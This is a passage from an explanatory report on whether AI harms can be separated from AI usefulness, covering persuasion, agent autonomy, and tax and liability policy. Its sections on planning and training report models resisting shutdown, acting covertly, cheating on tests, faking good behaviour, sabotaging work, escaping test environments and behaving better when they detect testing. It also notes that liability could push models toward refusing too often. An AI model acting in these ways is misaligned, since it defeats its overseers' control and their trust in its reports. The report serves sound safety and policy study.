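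The hidden arguments moved support for basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved support in another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The hidden version had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the site. Support moved only a little more among people who received the arguments, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

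The total effect on an electorate depends on reach as well as persuasive power. If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved their group by 21 points, the overall result would move by about one point, which could still decide a close election. Opinions on basic income were also easy to shift because few people have firm views on it. But the experimenters kept the chatbot restrained and did not train it for persuasion, so a determined company might persuade more effectively.

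### A dangerous capability or a matter of use?

Some researchers would regulate how people use AI's persuasive ability rather than limit the ability itself. Chen and colleagues call persuasion "a legitimate and central feature of democratic discourse" and locate the risk in conditions such as foreign interference or the targeting of vulnerable people. The harm can depend on who sends a text rather than on its wording, as with phishing emails. EU rules also mostly define harmful manipulation by its outcome. Velez and colleagues add the practical reason that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and look for a political shift. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid covert persuasion, because users of a covertly persuasive chatbot found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

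Others treat persuasion as a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation with cyberattacks and biological weapons as risks of malicious use. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could remove the shortage of skilled people that has limited scams and disinformation, and that whoever controls the best systems could gain influence. They add that an AI system with its own goals could persuade the people meant to check it. A rule on use would do little in that last case, because no user would be breaking it. Testing before release could at least show developers whether a new model is unusually persuasive.

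The evidence is stronger for testing models' persuasive ability than for capping it. A cap on a model's ability to use facts persuasively would remove much of what teachers, doctors and debunkers want from it, whereas a developer can train against deception with little loss to these users. A threshold based on model size would also miss the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which matched a much larger commercial model after persuasion training. Rules on use can miss this model too, because someone who runs it on their own computer can leave out the accuracy instruction, and the auditors may never see the conversations.

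## Can planning and autonomy be limited without losing usefulness?

An AI agent acts on its user's behalf instead of only giving answers or arguments. A firm might ask one to move its customer records to a cheaper database. The agent has to work out which programs depend on the records, copy the records, test the copy and switch the programs over. It may work for hours before anyone looks at the result.

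Limiting such an agent's autonomy can mean limiting any of four things: its ability to plan, or find steps that lead to a goal; its tendency to pursue unwanted ends, such as deleting the backup to save time; its permissions, such as the password to the database; and the breadth of its skills, from writing malware to translating Portuguese. The firm can quickly withhold a password and may not need the Portuguese, but it is paying for the agent's ability to plan.

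### Why the ability to plan looks entangled

A planner needs a model of how the world responds to actions, a way of searching through possible actions, and a goal. It looks for the sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that makes the goal g most likely:

best plan = the sequence with the highest P(g | a₁, …, aₙ)

Only g depends on what the plan is for. A better model of the world or a better search makes success more likely for almost any g, so a developer who makes an agent better at moving databases probably also makes it better at stealing them.

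A plan for a permitted goal can include steps that nobody wanted. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". Suppose an agent finishes 90% of its tasks if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it can prevent the interruption, the chance rises to 90%. The gain of nine percentage points is the same whether the agent is moving records or looking for a cure for malaria.

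The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about finishing its task. If its goal also gave enough weight to leaving the off switch alone, the agent would not interfere with it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation can help a system complete its task, but add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

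There is some evidence that the problem is real. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished. It is hard to train this out without also reducing useful persistence, because customers want an agent to keep going when its first attempt to copy a database fails. Hattiangadi and colleagues partly blame such persistence for the attack on Hugging Face.

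### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith turned these ideas into a step-by-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. Their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise of the argument a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

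| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems affordably by 2070 | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
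| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. According to the forum post *power seeking ai and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later.

The second premise is largely a claim that planning is hard to separate from the service. Carlsmith (2021), in the first draft of the report, gave three reasons to expect planners: they are useful, the available techniques may favour them, and planning may emerge as a by-product of sophistication even if nobody asks for it. The third premise is about propensity. It would be false if developers could cheaply train capable planners not to seek power, however useful planning was. Lowering its probability from 40% to 10% and keeping the other figures would reduce the overall probability from 5% to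 1.3%.

Some critics reply that catastrophe doesn't require agency in the AI, because people can supply it. The makers of the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, chose the target and did the planning themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. These critics are right, so weakening AI planners would leave much of the danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons in place. But a person who has to direct every step can run only a few operations at once. An AI that plans for itself removes that limit, and it can also pursue goals that no person chose.

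### Can training remove the tendency and leave the ability?

The most encouraging results so far come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which taught two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding relevant information. In tests unlike the training situations, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

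How developers present a task in training can also matter. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to sabotage work and fake good behaviour elsewhere. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept its skill at finding loopholes and still cheated on nearly every test, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

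Results from newer models suggest that capability can rise while unsafe behaviour falls. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding software flaws and tried less often to get out of a closed test environment. A comparison between two releases can't show which change in training was responsible, but the result is consistent with Sehwag and colleagues' finding that equally capable models differ greatly in how readily they use a forbidden tool.

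The low rates measured in the laboratory may understate how often models act covertly in ordinary use. Schoen and colleagues found that their models often recognised that they were being tested, and that this recognition itself made covert action less common. Even if the laboratory rate of 0.4% holds in ordinary use, an agent would act covertly about four times in every thousand tempting situations.

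A model may also have learned the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes "goal misgeneralization", in which a system behaves as its developers intended throughout training and testing, but not in a new situation. An agent that learned "don't delete backups when an engineer is watching" would pass every test that an engineer watched. Training can greatly reduce unwanted tendencies with little apparent loss of ability, but nobody can yet show that the remaining tendencies are harmless. This may not matter much for an office assistant, but it matters more for a system whose first failure could do irreversible damage.

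### Keeping the skill and leaving out the agent

Several researchers would rather not depend on training an agent to have good tendencies. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes getting the benefits of advanced AI from many bounded services. Each service performs a defined task with limited time and resources, delivers the result and stops. One could map the firm's database, another could write the copying program and a third could test it. An engineer would decide what to do with the results. Drexler argues that a large enough collection of such services could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing a long-term goal.

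The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a set of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants at a conference that April. It treats artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and suggests ways to leave out each one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has high intelligence in a narrow field but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could only drive.

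Contributors who revised the scheme in 2026 made the three remedies more practical. Developers can confine an agent to a closed environment, suppress its skills in dangerous subjects, or use a model no more intelligent than the job requires. The third option often loses little usefulness, since many people use a leading model for tasks as simple as summarising an email.

A biologist who wants the shape of a protein loses nothing from AlphaFold's lack of autonomy. Breadth can also be removed whenever the buyer needs only one job done. But a buyer who wants a general office assistant wants all three properties, and removing any of them removes part of that service. A narrow system also has to be good at its job, and that skill is harder to develop separately now that developers get most specialised skills by training a general model.

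### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the actions open to it), and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

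It would work in two stages. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The weight of each theory depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is:

weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

The answer to a question is then the average of what the theories predict, using these weights.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of software that proposes to install a patch. Suppose one theory says there is a 5% chance that the patch will stop the payroll system, and another says 80%. The second theory is three bits longer, so it starts with an eighth of the weight, but the data are four times as likely if it is true. The weights are therefore 8 to 4, or two thirds and one third, and the predicted chance of failure is

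2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 80% = 30%

A system that used only the theory it rated most likely would have estimated 5%. If the payroll has a 1% chance of failing when nobody installs the patch, installing it makes the odds of failure about 42 times as high. A guardrail would compare that increase with a preset limit, then block the patch or ask a person.

A Scientist AI must also have no incentive to distort its answers, so Bengio and colleagues want a training process that never rewards the system for what happens after it makes a prediction. They also want the system to record ordinary text as claims that somebody made, so that it can explain why people lie or want power without imitating them. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing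 in training would push it to do so.

The proof depends heavily on those assumptions. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that anyone can turn the predictor back into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The predictor still has the intelligence that makes its predictions valuable, so using it this way brings back the danger.

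Nobody has measured how much service a Scientist AI would lose, because no full-strength version exists. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build one. That is about a ten-thousandth of what five technology companies invested in the same year. A forecaster or a scientist choosing between hypotheses might lose very little. The firm that wanted its database moved would get an excellent estimate of what could go wrong, but would still need someone else to move it.

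### Why agents tend to beat tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) makes the standard objection to all such proposals. It argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs, which only inform the people who decide and act. One reason is economic, since a system that acts for itself doesn't have to wait for a person. The other is that agency improves intelligence, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem will learn more than one that passively receives data.

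Bengio and colleagues dispute part of the second reason. A predictor can calculate which experiment would most reduce its uncertainty, and a person or a simple program can then run it, so science may not need an agent that pursues a particular result. This is plausible for a laboratory experiment that takes a week, but less convincing for a programming task with hundreds of one-second experiments, each of which depends on the one before.

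They largely concede the economic point, writing that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems, and they see global coordination as the only solution. If Gwern is right, a safe, useful tool could still lose its customers to something riskier. A company deciding whether to limit autonomy would then have to consider how far it would fall behind competitors, and that loss could be much larger than the one its users would notice if every company accepted the same limit.

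### Autonomy as a setting

An AI system can fall between a tool and a fully autonomous agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement, and argues that a developer can choose it separately from capability. In the paper's example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

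| User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report when asked |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks |
| Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for the user's views on where to look |
| Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, help with obstacles and consent to important actions |
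| Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator can safely run all day without supervision, while one with access to a company's bank account may ask before every payment.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts Feng and colleagues with Morris and colleagues, who suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as capabilities improve. The two views are compatible if ability sets the maximum level and the operator chooses a lower one. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe such a system at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-point scale, then decide how much it may do, considering the possible damage, whether someone could reverse it and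 who would answer for it. The company has held a capable data-engineering agent to a lower level than its skills would allow.

How much autonomy to give an AI agent depends largely on whether its actions can be undone. Zheng and colleagues point out that a programmer can undo an agent's changes to stored code, whereas a command to an industrial chemical process is irreversible. They expect most real applications to stay at the three lowest levels of autonomy, where people either act themselves or supervise.

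An operator who cuts an agent's permissions may also cut the service it provides. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that an agent can gain autonomy only if outside direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. More oversight likewise means less autonomy, and the user has to spend time providing it.

### What it costs to ask permission

Suppose an agent can finish a project in one hour that would take a freelancer 11.5 hours. The agent uses 120 steps, and each step has a 0.5% chance of doing serious damage. The chance of at least one damaging step is then 1 − 0.995^120, or about 45%.

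The user can require the agent to ask before each step. In this example, each request waits ten minutes because the user is busy, and then takes a minute to check. An attentive user catches 90% of the damaging steps, but a bored one who spends six seconds on each request catches only 25%. The user could instead ask to see only the 12 most consequential steps, which include 80% of the damaging ones.

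| Arrangement | User's time | Time to finish | Labour saved | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | None | 1 hour | 100% | 45% |
| Every step, attentive user | 2 hours | 23 hours | 83% | 6% |
| Every step, bored user | 12 minutes | 21 hours | 98% | 36% |
| The 12 most consequential steps, attentive user | 12 minutes | 3 hours | 98% | 15% |

Checking every step removes most of the danger but gives up 17% of the labour saved. It also makes the agent take twice as long as the freelancer, which defeats the purpose if the service is getting the job done quickly. Checking only the consequential steps removes about two thirds of the danger and gives up 2% of the labour saved. The first reductions in danger therefore sacrifice much less of the service than later ones.

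The figures are invented, but they show where the arrangement can fail. Feng and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", in which users stop reading what they approve. The bored user in the table is only slightly safer despite a long delay. They also warn that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. If only 40% of the damaging steps were among the 12, the chance of damage would be 32% instead of 15%. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that no single arrangement of human involvement suits every use, as one would expect if the results depend so much on the user's attention and the kind of mistake.

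Better agents need approval less but are slowed more by it. If the agent in the example becomes ten times faster, it could finish alone in six minutes, but with approval at every step it would still take 22 hours. A firm with a thousand agents would need 2,000 hours of human attention to check one project from each. Faster agents therefore increase the pressure to remove the person, even if the danger is unchanged.

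### The rising value of working alone

The best evidence on how much people would give up by refusing to let agents work alone comes from freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 of them, in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each includes a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. An agent is given the brief and files and does the project, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

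In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a 41.3% success rate for Claude Fable 5.2. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for testing, that is a rise from about 6 successful projects to about 95.

A firm that banned unsupervised agents in 2025 would have given up almost nothing on work of this kind. By late 2026, it could lose up to two projects in five under the same ban. The actual loss would be smaller, since an employee could use the same model as an assistant and still save time. But the loss from limiting autonomy has grown very quickly, and a company may notice it within a year of adopting a rule that seemed to sacrifice nothing.

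Limiting the ability itself would also make the service much less useful. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% on the index. Both are strong models, but replacing Fable 5.2 with either would roughly halve the number of successful projects. As with exploits that need several steps, small weaknesses add up over a long project. The index doesn't separate planning from drawing, programming or understanding a brief, so some of the difference will come from those skills.

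Limiting the agent's permissions seems to reduce its usefulness much less on these projects. The agent's job is to turn one set of files into another, and it could do most of that on an isolated computer with no access to a bank account, a customer's inbox or a live database. A client could inspect the result before using it, as clients already do with freelancers. The client would have to inspect it anyway, because nearly 59% of the projects still fall below the professional standard.

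However, this is partly because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with other people, projects whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which covers the databases and servers behind a website. Moving the firm's customer records would probably not have qualified. An agent can practise that job on a copy, but eventually somebody has to give it the password to the real database or type in the commands themselves.

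## Which policy tools fit separable harms, and which fit entangled ones?

A government can tax a harm, set a standard that limits it, or make whoever causes it pay for the damage. Each gives a company a reason to reduce the harm, but the result depends on whether the company can remove the harm and keep the service. If it can, it will do so wherever that is cheaper than paying. If the harm comes from the ability that customers are buying, the company can only sell less, sell something worse, or pay.

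A hypothetical company's product brings in $100 million a year before running costs. A new tax on harm will cost it $10 million a year if it changes nothing. If the harm is a by-product and the cost of cleaning it up follows the climate curve with a = 0.1 and b = 2.6, the company will remove 55% of the harm. At that point, the next small cut would cost as much as the tax it saves. The company then spends $2.1 million on cleaning and pays $4.5 million in tax.

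Now suppose that every cut in the harm reduces sales by the same proportion. Removing half the harm would save $5 million in tax but lose $50 million in sales, so the company removes none of it and pays the full $10 million. Raising the tax doesn't reduce the harm until the tax reaches $100 million, when the company closes.

Real markets are less abrupt, because the company would raise its price and lose the customers who valued the product least. The harm would fall a little, but only because people used the product less. Standards work in much the same way. A power station can meet a limit on sulphur per megawatt-hour by fitting a limestone spray. If the limit is on how well a model can find software flaws, the developer meets it by selling a model that finds fewer of them.

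### A carbon tax on AI

A Pigouvian tax charges people for the damage they do to others. In *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, Jiang (2026) proposes a uniform Pigouvian tax on AI's carbon emissions and argues that it would not deter AI development if governments designed it properly.

The figures for America's largest data centres support this. Their electricity emits about 313 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so a tax of $100 a tonne would add $31 to the price of a megawatt-hour, compared with $5 for electricity that emits 50 grams. An operator would therefore switch to the cleaner electricity if it cost less than $26 extra per megawatt-hour. If it cost $50 extra, which is a high guess, the tax would have to reach about $190 a tonne to make operators switch. Even if nobody switched, the $100 tax would cost the 403 data centres that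 Guidi and colleagues studied about $2.6 billion a year, or less than 1% of what five technology companies invested in 2025.

The effect of a tax depends on exactly what the government taxes. If it taxed electricity instead of carbon, a data centre running on wind would pay as much as one running on coal, so the tax would give operators no reason to switch. They could reduce their tax only by using more efficient equipment or doing less computing. If a carbon tax applied only to AI, data centres could avoid it by buying power from existing dams. A carbon tax on all electricity would close that loophole.

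### Taking care and doing less

Economists who study accidents have a similar distinction. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates the care people take from how much of an activity they do. A driver can protect pedestrians by slowing down near a school, which is care, or by making fewer trips, which is a lower level of activity. If x is the level of care and y the level of activity, society wants to maximise

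benefit to the driver(x, y) − y × expected harm per mile(x)

Under the negligence rule, drivers who cause an accident pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Both rules give drivers a reason to be careful, but only strict liability gives them a reason to drive less.

Suppose that even careful driving causes an average of 10 cents of injury to pedestrians per mile, and that a drive is worth 4 cents a mile to the driver. Under negligence, a careful driver doesn't have to pay for injuries, so they take the drive even though each mile does 6 cents more harm than good. Under strict liability, they would have to pay for those injuries, so they stay home. Careful taxi firms also owe nothing under negligence, so their fares leave out the cost of injuries and people take too many rides.

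Companies can remove most of a separable harm by taking care, so negligence liability can address it. Most of an entangled risk remains after a company has taken every reasonable precaution, and negligence liability gives the company no incentive to reduce it further. Shavell notes that a tax on the activity could provide one.

Courts could in principle decide that someone had driven too much, but they would need to know how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce, and Shavell doubts they are competent to judge this. Deciding how many models with expert hacking skills the world should have would be at least as hard. Shavell adds that the same problem affects anything else courts leave out of the standard of care, such as research into safer technology. If reasonable care means using the safeguards that already exist, a developer is not liable for failing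 to invent better ones. This is a serious gap for AI, where a risk may be entangled only because nobody has yet found a way to separate it.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

If the only remedy for a harm is to use AI less, society has to decide how much less. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; final journal version 2024) analyzes this choice for the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. Society can choose only T, the number of years to use AI. The model assumes that society can't have the growth without the risk, so the risk is fully entangled.

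Consumption per person starts at c₀ and reaches c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the utility, or benefit, of a year of life at consumption c, with death counted as zero. Society should choose T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running AI a little longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is the extra chance of extinction times what people would lose, or δ × u(c). The benefit is the extra consumption, gc, times u′(c), the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, so that δu(c) = gcu′(c), or

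u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/δ

On the left side, dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the value of a year of life into an amount of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it as a multiple of annual consumption per person. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The right side, g/δ, is the growth society gets per unit of risk. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises until it reaches g/δ.

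With growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, and AI should run until the ratio has risen from 6 to that level. How long this takes depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. At a risk aversion of 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The ratio is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10%, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

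At a risk aversion of 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes only about 4.5 years. Jones's results agree with these calculations.

| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 98% |

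If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, below 6, so AI should not run at all. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and the calculation is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on them than for deciding when to stop.

The answer also depends on what AI provides. In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. With a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% a year would justify at most a 4.9% chance of extinction, and infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%. If AI brought the 10% growth and also halved the death rate, the acceptable chance would rise to 29%, because longer lives make up for lost lives in a way that more goods cannot. Much of the benefit society would lose by stopping AI may therefore be medical.

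### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If society spends x, the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the chance with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In the main example, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one half. Spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part.

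On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The sum is so large because American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Even ignoring future generations, avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

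Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third.

Spending looks so attractive in the model because it is assumed to lower the risk without slowing growth, so society loses only the money it spends. The parameter φ determines how separable the risk is. If money can remove half of the risk, society should spend 15.8% of GDP. If it can remove only a fifth, the figure falls to 5.9%, and at a tenth it is zero. Spending falls to zero because money buys too little safety at that point. The risk may still be unacceptable, but the model leaves out the option of slowing down.

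Jones's two papers are compatible, because safety spending can remove the separable part of the risk and the stopping rule can address the rest. If safety research cuts the risk from 2% a year to 1% without slowing growth, then at a risk aversion of 2, the time society should run AI rises from zero to 4.5 years. People who want more AI therefore have a good reason to pay for safety research. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be lowered any further.

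### When developers cannot pay for the damage

Taxes and liability both depend on the company being able to pay. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines what happens when it can't. In the 2024 revision of their model, a developer chooses how far to push an algorithm beyond the state of the art. Going further makes the product more useful and its harms more uncertain.

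If the government could charge the developer for all the harm that actually occurred, the developer would make the right choice. But the law limits how much a company can lose, and in the model the tax cannot exceed revenue. Suppose a product would bring in $10 billion in revenue and has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the revenue. But the tax is capped at $10 billion, so the developer expects to pay only $0.5 billion and releases the product.

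Charging the expected $50 billion in advance would prevent the release. However, the government would first have to estimate the damage, then collect large sums for disasters that mostly never happen. It would also have to charge overly optimistic developers more, which would give them a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, revised the argument so that it no longer depends on limited liability. In their version, the developer has already designed the product and believes it is safer than the rest of society does. The best tax at full release is zero if the product does more good than harm, and all of its revenue if it does more harm than good. This tax amounts to a permit or a ban, as in the opening example, where the company either ignored the tax or closed.

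They recommend testing and approval instead. The regulator lets a limited number of people use the product, then approves or withdraws it depending on the result. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has tested financial products this way since 2015, and more than 50 regulators now do the same. Testing and approval achieve the best possible outcome in the 2025 model but fall short of it in the 2024 version, where developers know that a regulator will be tempted to approve a risky product once someone has paid to build it.

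The models assume that a trial does little damage and that the regulator can reverse a release. Both assumptions are reasonable for a new kind of bank account, but less so for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, or for a trial with a thousand honest users, which may not reveal what a single criminal would do. Guerreiro and colleagues count attacks by hired experts as a form of testing. Such attacks help show what a criminal would do, but they don't stop some AI systems from detecting that they are being tested.

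Gans finds that liability often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Firms that expect to pay for harm will consider how likely it is, but can still use the technology where it is especially valuable. In Gans's model, though, the harm is at most twice the size of a single improvement in the technology, and the law makes firms pay for it. The conclusion is therefore plausible for harms of ordinary size, but gives little support for relying on liability to prevent a catastrophe.

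### The questions courts already ask

Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, already has tests for whether a harm is separable. Many American courts call a product's design defective only if the maker could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. Someone who loses a finger to a lawn mower can point out that a guard would have prevented the injury without making the mower cut grass any worse. That argument isn't available to someone cut by a kitchen knife, because a blunt knife is not a reasonable alternative.

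The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' illness had a safer alternative, since changing what it predicted removed most of the bias. Courts are still working out when software counts as a product, but where it does, they would need to compare it with such an alternative. A company harmed by a model that finds software flaws could not easily point to a version that was equally useful to defenders but useless to intruders. It might instead point to a safer way to release the model. Anthropic puts strong cyber safeguards on the public version of its best model, so a rival that published a similar model's parameters could find it hard to argue that it had no alternative.

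Courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care (Shavell 2018, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*). Blasting rock is the usual example, since even a careful crew can send a stone through a neighbour's roof. A danger that remains despite reasonable care is close to the definition of an entangled risk.

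Shavell considers it a logical error to limit strict liability to uncommon activities. If an activity remains dangerous despite reasonable care, it causes more accidents as more people do it, so being common is no reason to exempt it. The limit could matter a great deal for AI, because abilities that only two or three companies have today may be common in a year.

### Should developers of advanced AI be strictly liable?

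In Noema magazine, Weil argues for strict liability on much the same grounds as Shavell. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts hearing negligence claims about AI to likewise ignore whether it was reasonable to train and release a poorly understood system at all.

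Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, says AI's creators admit they don't know what it can do, for good or ill. If nobody can say what a careful developer would have foreseen, it is hard to prove that a developer was careless, and strict liability would remove the need for an injured person to prove it. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, would apply strict liability only to the most powerful systems and only after a catastrophe. Tsalidis warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. This is a good reason to want a deterrent, but such a failure would probably bankrupt the developer, so strict liability would deter it less than the size of the damage suggests.

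*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence. If a model taught programming so well that a novice learned enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and emptied it, the developer would have to compensate the victim under a general rule of strict liability. The developer could reduce this risk only by making the model teach everyone less.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm they caused while collecting only part of the benefit. Someone might ask a model what dose of a common medicine is safe. If the developer must pay whenever a user misuses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse far too often, because it gains almost nothing from the many people the answer would help.

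Shavell would pair strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy gives a developer no reason to answer any particular question. A subsidy for each useful answer might give one, but probably no government could run such a scheme. This argument seems right for everyday uses but is less convincing for rare and extreme abilities, such as designing a new pathogen, which few ordinary users would miss.

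A narrower rule could impose strict liability only for such abilities. Ramakrishnan expects two legal obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users, and the ability may become common as more developers acquire it. Legislators could remove both obstacles, but judges would find that harder to do on their own.

Ramakrishnan would also make it easier to sue for negligence when a model malfunctions. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, anyone injured could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Developers would remain responsible for failures that better training might have prevented, but would not be liable every time someone misuses a model's ability to teach.

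A developer that looks for dangers in its own model creates evidence that a future opponent can use in court, so fear of lawsuits can discourage the research that safety depends on. No liability rule solves this problem. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or independent experts need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks.

### The cost of sorting a harm wrongly

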